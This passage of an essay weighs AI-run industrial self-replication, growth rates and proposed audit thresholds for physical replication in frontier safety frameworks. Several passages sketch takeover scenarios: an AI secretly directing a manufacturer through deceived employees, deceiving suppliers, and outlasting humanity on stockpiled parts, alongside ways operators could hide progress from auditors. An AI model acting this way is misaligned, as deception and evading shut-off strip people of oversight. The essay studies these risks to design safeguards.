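Binder adds robots and computing as two more industries, with a robot body costing $30,000 and doing the work of about four people. He finds that the economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

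The 20-month figure seems to leave out construction delays. Without them, his model gives a doubling time of ten months, and halving reinvestment halves the growth rate, which doubles that time to 20 months. His technical version, with delays and more expensive mining, has a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Halving that rate gives a doubling time of about 28 months, still far shorter than the few decades that physical output takes to double today.

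An obvious objection is that nobody would run an automated economy with the methods of 2017. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder argues that better-suited methods would shorten doubling times to four to eight months. Companies without human staff would need no offices. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. And if labour is nearly free, a steel mill from 1947, with more workers and less machinery, could be a better investment than a modern one. The saving on offices is the most convincing of the three arguments. Binder himself questions how much cheaper real equipment can be made.

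Binder's answer on tasks that resist automation is weaker. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists the pace of automation and production bottlenecks among nine arguments against a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the task. If the task is repairing a machine that only 500 engineers understand, a 20-fold expansion needs 10,000 of them, and former drivers can't fill the gap until somebody trains them.

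### The slow start from today's economy

Like the invented economy with too little steel, today's economy makes the wrong mix of goods for maximum growth, with many services and consumer goods but too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the shift to a faster-growing mix industry by industry, while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Binder measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply.

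| Utilities output | Present working hours, no delays | Round-the-clock work, no delays | Round-the-clock work, half-year delays, half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

The first doubling takes much longer than the second because the economy is still building the industries that build everything else. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed this up further, since the machinery makers can't expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are of little use for making factories.

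Machine tools are one of the shortages at the start, but they need not be in the long run. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that the machine-tool industry could produce enough in about a month to replace its own equipment and everything its suppliers use. That figure is an average for the whole industry, however, and a surplus of ordinary lathes doesn't help a factory that is short of the special gear cutters for strain-wave reducers.

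The same problem affects chips. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder was sceptical because chips make up a small share of the machinery such an economy needs, but he acknowledged that he hadn't investigated in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. Under the scarcest-part rule, chips could limit growth even if they make up a small share of the total. Binder's model includes the cost of chips, but it can't show whether ASML and its suppliers could double their output of lithography machines every year.

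### Construction time and energy payback

Construction delays do more damage the faster an economy grows. Suppose machinery produces k times its own value in new machinery each year, but new machinery takes L years to come into use. The machinery entering service today is the output of a smaller economy L years ago, so

g = k × e^(−gL)

| Output of machinery per year | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
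|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to its own value | Doubles in 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| Four times its own value | Doubles in 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |

Machinery that is four times as productive makes growth four times as fast if there is no delay, but only about twice as fast if there is a two-year delay. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is possible, but most factories take one to two years. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't buy all the materials on the first day.

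Energy also limits how fast the system can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels needs at least about seven days to double (10 × ln 2), even if it uses all its energy to make more panels.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates a much longer payback time for the whole solar power industry, about 1.6 years with current technology, so an economy that relied on it couldn't double in less than 13 months. Once the model includes every other industry, the doubling time is about 17 months, compared with seven months for an economy that burns fossil fuels. Binder also describes a lightweight solar power system with a payback time of about ten days, but it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Existing technology supports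 his estimate of one to two years, but not growth measured in weeks.

All these figures are rates that an economy could reach if AI could do all human work and its owners chose growth. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That criticism is fair, and Binder himself notes that governments could slow deployment, though he doubts they could prevent it everywhere.

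### A small seed cut off from suppliers

An economy "built from scratch" can grow at Binder's maximum rate only once it contains every industry in the right proportions, though he writes that the rate applies to it equally. His equations set no minimum size for an industry, so under them an economy one-millionth the size of America's would grow just as fast. Its equipment, buildings and infrastructure would be worth about $34 million in total. One of ASML's latest lithography machines costs $380 million, so an economy that small couldn't own one.

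A small seed can avoid this problem by staying connected to a large economy. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, investors spend a fixed share of American output each year on a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the whole existing economy in about five years if they spend 13 per cent of output, and in about twelve if they spend 0.1 per cent. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because the sector's own growth soon exceeds the investment. But the sector can buy whatever it lacks in the meantime, which a seed without suppliers can't do.

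Small machines do have the advantage of speed. Freitas and Merkle compared replicator designs and found that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a system 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long. They expect replicators a metre or more across to need months or years. The trend is a loose guide because it includes unbuilt designs, such as NASA's lunar factory, whose one-year copying time was a trial value.

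The engineer Carl Feynman proposes a small seed called the "Autofac" in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). It is a 50-kilogram metal shed, about a metre across, containing robot arms and machine tools. It would build a copy of itself in about a month from 60 kilograms of supplied steel castings, electronics and other parts. Feynman scaled down an ordinary machine shop by a factor of five, because most machining then goes about five times faster. Tolerances have to shrink by the same factor, so a bearing that could be 10 micrometres out in the full-size shop could be only 2 micrometres out in the shed.

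Feynman accepts that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself is the entire economy, so he designed his machine to depend on imports. He believes that only 2 per cent of its weight, about one kilogram per copy, has to be something other than steel or lubricant. Readers objected that he had underestimated the difficulty of those inputs, particularly the electronics and cutting tools. He proposed making the tools from hardened steel, but one reader pointed out that this steel also contains uncommon metals.

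If his estimate is right, and steel and lubricant are plentiful, one truck could deliver enough of the other parts (a ton) for 1,000 copies, or about ten months of doubling. But most of the Autofac's software runs in a distant data centre, so copying would stop if the connection failed, even if there were parts left.

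## Setting a threshold and deciding what it triggers

A measurement of replication can serve as a threshold only if it is linked to serious harm, leaves enough warning time, and produces the same result when separate assessors apply it to the same factory. Somebody must also have agreed on a response, which is likely to be expensive.

OpenAI's handling of its new model Astra shows a threshold in use. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have this ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company required extra monitoring and its strictest security for work on Astra, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for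 two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

The pause was partly a reaction to a separate security incident, so it isn't clear what the threshold would have achieved alone. But OpenAI did act before its tests were complete, which it could do because it controls the model, the tests and the training. No single company controls all the mines, chip plants and robot factories that physical replication requires.

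The warning time depends on how fast the system grows. Suppose its machinery becomes dangerous at size S and doubles every D months, and people need T months to notice that it has crossed the threshold and carry out the response. The threshold can then be no higher than

S ÷ 2^(T/D)

An annual audit could detect a crossing 12 months late and take six more months to publish. If the response takes another year, T is 30 months. If the machinery doubles every year, the threshold then has to be less than a fifth of the dangerous size. If it doubles every three months, the threshold has to be about a thousandth of that size, or a quarter if people can cut T to six months. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses the same problem in AI models with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

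### What existing frameworks cover

Google's framework sets no threshold for physical replication. Neither do Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* or OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Developer | Areas with thresholds | Closest approach to physical replication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Names robotics and energy as fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now evaluates only AI research |
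| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Nothing on making machines |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Lists "physical autonomy" as an emerging area, without a working threshold |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | At the top level for loss of control, a model can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" |

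Physical autonomy, as Meta uses the term, concerns AI that uses machines to hurt people or destroy infrastructure, for example with a swarm of drones. Meta suggests a simple first test: having a model fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house. A model that failed would need no further testing, but one that passed might still be unable to make any part of the drone.

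OpenAI's wording on biological weapons would be easier to adapt. A model reaches the top level if, once people connect it to equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. Similarly, a model could reach a replication threshold if, once connected to a factory, it can complete every step of making a second factory.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and doesn't list physical replication among the dangers for any of them. Some companies consider autonomous replication, which METR defines as a model copying itself across servers, managing its own deployment and earning money to keep going. Researchers already test models for this software self-replication. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes autonomous replication as a research topic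 that doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for a tracked risk.

Those criteria help explain why physical replication is missing. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta's four criteria are similar, as are the four features that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Physical replication is slow, so it would have to qualify as irreversible, which is plausible for a large industry that no longer needs people. It does worst on measurability, which is a fair reason to leave it out today but also a reason to develop the measurements.

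Official rules allow a replication threshold but don't require one. METR quotes a clause of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither clause mentions physical replication. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy both sets of rules, covers only the four areas in the table.

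Definitions of catastrophe don't fit replication well either. OpenAI's definition covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The British government's risk register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, sets the level at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. A factory that doubled its machinery every few months would meet neither definition until it caused harm on that scale.

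### Four possible thresholds

A threshold could plausibly be based on any of four measurements: the closure ratio, the time a system can run on stockpiled imports, the number of people it requires, and its doubling time. The time on stockpiled imports depends on which import would run out first. A factory with enough bearings for 20 months, control boards for 14 and cutting tools for two can run for two months. One delivery of cutting tools could raise that to 14 months without any improvement in the AI.

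| Candidate | What it would catch | What it would miss | How an operator could hide progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure ratio, by part type | A factory learning to make more kinds of its own parts | One missing part that stops everything; speed; human work | Buy parts it could make, or move a workshop into a separate company |
| Months on stockpiled imports | A system that could outlast a cut-off by its suppliers | An AI that keeps its suppliers by paying or deceiving them | Store the parts in a supplier's warehouse next door |
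| People required | People losing the power to stop the system by leaving | Whether the remaining people would actually refuse to work | Keep staff in jobs that machines could do |
| Doubling time | Growth too fast for audits and laws to follow | A small system that survives without growing | Run the machines slowly, or leave new ones in storage |

The last column is based on the assumption that operators want to look less capable than they are. Builders of self-printing printers had the opposite incentive, and could raise their score by adding unnecessary plastic. A company that faced restrictions above 80 per cent closure would have good reason to keep buying gearboxes that it could make itself. An auditor could choose a few bought parts at random and ask the operator to make them in the factory. That test would reveal a hidden ability only if the operator tried its best, so the auditor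 would also need to inspect the machines and their programs.

The number of people a system requires and the number of months it can run on stockpiled imports have the clearest links to harm. Human workers and outside suppliers can each stop an AI-run system by withdrawing, and these figures measure how effective that would be. The stockpile figure also covers the extinction scenario in which an AI only has to outlast humanity and never needs to build a new chip. Doubling time is a poor measure of danger by itself, since a fast-growing factory may be firmly under human control, but it determines how early the other thresholds have to be. The closure ratio is most useful for explaining why a system has become less dependent, but a factory at 99 per cent may be just as easy to stop as one at 50 per cent.

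### An illustrative scale

The scale below is illustrative, and no developer or government uses it. Its numbers are my judgements, and others could reasonably set them higher or lower. The scale applies to factories and supply chains in which AI does most of the planning and machine control.

| Level | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial production | AI directs machines that make or assemble parts for similar machines. Output stops within a day if people leave. | The operator reports its closure by part type, its stocks and its staff hours every year. |
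| 2. Unattended production | In a 30-day trial without people, the AI keeps production going and clears every fault. | Outside auditors visit every six months. Staff regularly test a shut-off that the AI can't override. |
| 3. Assisted replication | The machines make a second working set within a year, and the second set makes a third. People do less than a tenth of the physical work. | The operator needs permission for each further set. Suppliers report large orders of chips and precision parts. |
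| 4. Near-independence | The AI's whole supply chain could run for a year with fewer than 10,000 people, or for a year on its stocks alone. | Governments stop further expansion until auditors confirm that people can still shut the chain down. |

Two additional rules would make it less likely that a response comes too late. If auditors can't rule out a level, they treat the system as having reached it, as OpenAI has sometimes done with its models. If the machinery doubles in less than six months, the response for the next level applies immediately.

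Level 2 requires AI direction and fault recovery because FANUC's robot cells would have met a threshold based only on running time more than two decades ago. Level 4's figure of 10,000 people comes from the range in which Cotra thinks an AI might manage with a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Nobody has shown that 10,000 is safer than 20,000 or more dangerous than 5,000.

A factory that reached Level 3 could keep operating if its owner showed auditors a reliable shut-off and a complete record of where the new machines went. Most AI developers' frameworks take a similar approach, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They use one threshold to identify an ability that could enable extreme harm, then another to determine whether safeguards are good enough for work to continue.

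Auditors would also have to decide what to compare each factory with. A fixed standard, such as the amount of human work in factories in 2025, stays clear but may put careful companies at a disadvantage if others ignore it. Comparing each factory with its competitors avoids that problem, but the Forum warns that it can lead to "risk creep". If every company automated a little more each year, none would stand out. A fixed standard seems better for replication because the danger comes from how independent the whole system is, however many companies contributed to it.

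The responses are the least reliable part of any such scale. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic first promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it substantially rewrote its policy, which now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2026 Meta changed the response at its highest level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

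Anthropic's argument applies more strongly to factories. A robot maker that stopped at Level 3 could lose its customers to a rival in another country within a year or two. Level 3 and Level 4 responses would therefore need legal backing, probably from several governments. A company could adopt Level 1 reporting on its own at little cost.

### The case against a replication threshold

In the Foresight Institute post that compares his two nanofactories, Hall rejects the whole idea of such a threshold, calling self-replication "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. He argues that the nanofactory that makes blocks out of acetylene can't copy itself but would do more than the other to help a government such as Iran's build a complete nanotechnology industry. A present-day equivalent is a chip plant, which can't build another chip plant but would help a hostile state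 far more than a robot that assembles copies of itself out of kits.

He is right that replication is a poor measure of power, and a threshold for it can't replace controls on powerful equipment. A government has engineers and workers, so it has little need for a machine that works without them. But he also rejects replication as a test for runaway machines, and his example is less persuasive there. The nanofactory in that example can copy itself only while someone delivers cassettes of finished blocks. A yes-or-no test would make it look dangerous, while measuring how many months it could run on stockpiled cassettes would show how easily people could stop it. His argument defeats a threshold based on whether a machine can copy itself, but it is much weaker against one based on what the machine still needs from outside.

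A more damaging objection is that an AI could act through people. Suppose an AI gains control of a manufacturer with 50,000 employees, who believe that its orders come from their managers. On the day it takes over, the company's closure ratio, stocks, staff numbers and doubling time are the same as the day before, so an assessor would get no warning, however low the threshold was set.

Cotra accepts this possibility, but argues in Planned Obsolescence that an AI attempting a takeover would be trying to become more self-sufficient, so people could spot the danger earlier by watching for signs of this. These might include unexplained orders for spare parts, or proposals to remove the last technicians from a power station. This is a good reason to collect the data, but not to rely on the threshold as a first line of defence. The threshold would mainly protect people's remaining ability to stop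 an AI by refusing to work, so it has to operate alongside tests for deception and manipulation.

Critics can also object that replication measures an industry's deployment of AI rather than a model's ability. A new model might be able to run an entire factory while every factory is still at Level 1. Responsibility is also unclear, because one company's model may direct another company's robots in a third company's building.

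Cotra's milestone depends on deployment, which she calls "a feature rather than a bug." She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability existed. She argues that AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves. Someone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future, which is what she wants a forecasting target to reveal.

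Cotra's defence is stronger for forecasting than for triggering precautions. Two years is a small error in a ten-year forecast, but if machinery doubles every year, a two-year delay in taking precautions lets the amount of machinery quadruple. She also expects an ambiguous period in which many robots are at work, people still do occasional tasks, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable. Under a rule that requires proof of near-independence, governments might do nothing throughout that period.

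Existing frameworks, however, commonly count deployment. One of Google's thresholds for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially. One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The best answer to the objection is to use both kinds of evidence. Developers could test whether a new model can plan machining, direct assembly and recover from faults, while factory operators report what AI already does. If a model passed the tests, the next round of factory audits would happen sooner, before companies had time to install the model everywhere.

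### Who could collect the data

Factory operators have most of the necessary records, including parts lists, purchase orders, station logs and staff hours. AI developers can record the instructions their models send to machines. Suppliers of chips and gear reducers know who is placing unusually large orders, which would help reveal a stockpile in an undeclared warehouse. National statistics offices collect figures on employment and trade between industries, but their categories are too broad to identify one indispensable gear cutter.

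Companies will be reluctant to share parts lists with competitors or the public. An independent auditor could inspect the lists in confidence and publish only the factory's level and a short account of the evidence. AI developers have begun to accept similar arrangements. Anthropic aims to have outside experts review its risk reports, and Meta publishes safety reports but can remove trade secrets from them if it explains the removals where it safely can.

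Auditors should test their method before anyone attaches penalties to it. Two teams could assess the same factory independently. If one put it at Level 2 and the other at Level 3, the definitions would be too loose to justify refusing permission for a new plant. A trial at 10 or 20 factories would also show which records companies already keep and how much the audit costs.

Level 4 is much harder to assess because it covers a whole supply chain, often across many countries. No auditor could visit every mine and power station. A sample of sites would give a rough headcount but could easily miss the one site that all the others depend on, so auditors would have to trace the scarcest imports one by one.

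### Keeping replicators dependent on a controlled input

Designers could prevent a system from ever becoming independent instead of waiting for it to do so. This idea is central to the Foresight Guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, which grew out of a workshop held by the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the final version of 1999–2000, reproduce the main rules. The first development principle is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

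The guidelines suggest several ways to achieve this. A replicator could depend completely on one artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. It could need instructions broadcast from outside, or stop working on a fixed date. Designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it instead of producing a slightly different machine. Replication systems should also keep audit trails, and insurers could offer discounts to organisations that certify their compliance.

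Support for the guidelines was voluntary. The nanotechnology company Zyvex became their first corporate supporter in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought them perhaps "a bit too cautious". The guidelines also influenced a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2003, which called for a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, a much less demanding question because scientists had already demonstrated self-assembly.

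Freitas and Merkle believe that broadcast control and dependence on vitamins would make replication almost impossible outside a very artificial setting. That is plausible for a microscopic device with a fixed design, but less convincing for a factory run by a capable AI, which could redesign its products to avoid the missing input or buy it. A useful controlled input would have to be hard to make and hard to replace, come from few suppliers, and run out soon after deliveries stopped.

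AI processors meet the first three conditions better than any other part, but an existing stock of them would run out slowly. If a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Cutting off the supply would therefore limit growth long before it stopped the systems already running.

Control chips are a poor choice for restriction because they are easy to stockpile and many kinds of machine use them. A restriction on carbide cutting tools would take effect faster than one on any other precision part because the tools wear out so quickly, but a factory could store them cheaply or go back to steel ones. Designers can replace strain-wave reducers with other gears. Restricting either the cutting tools or the reducers would hurt thousands of ordinary machine shops.

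Broadcast control has a closer equivalent in today's robots. If the AI directing them runs in a distant data centre, people could stop the robots within seconds by cutting the connection, as long as the robots could not work without it. This safeguard would disappear if companies installed capable models on each robot, or if the AI gained control of the data centre.

The guidelines call for designers to build in dependence deliberately, but robot factories depend on chips and precision parts only because these are hard to make. Companies have good reason to reduce that dependence, and Terafab's owners plan to make their own processors. To use chips as a controlled input, regulators would have to limit who could own both a chip plant and the robots to run it, and persuade other chip-making countries to do the same.
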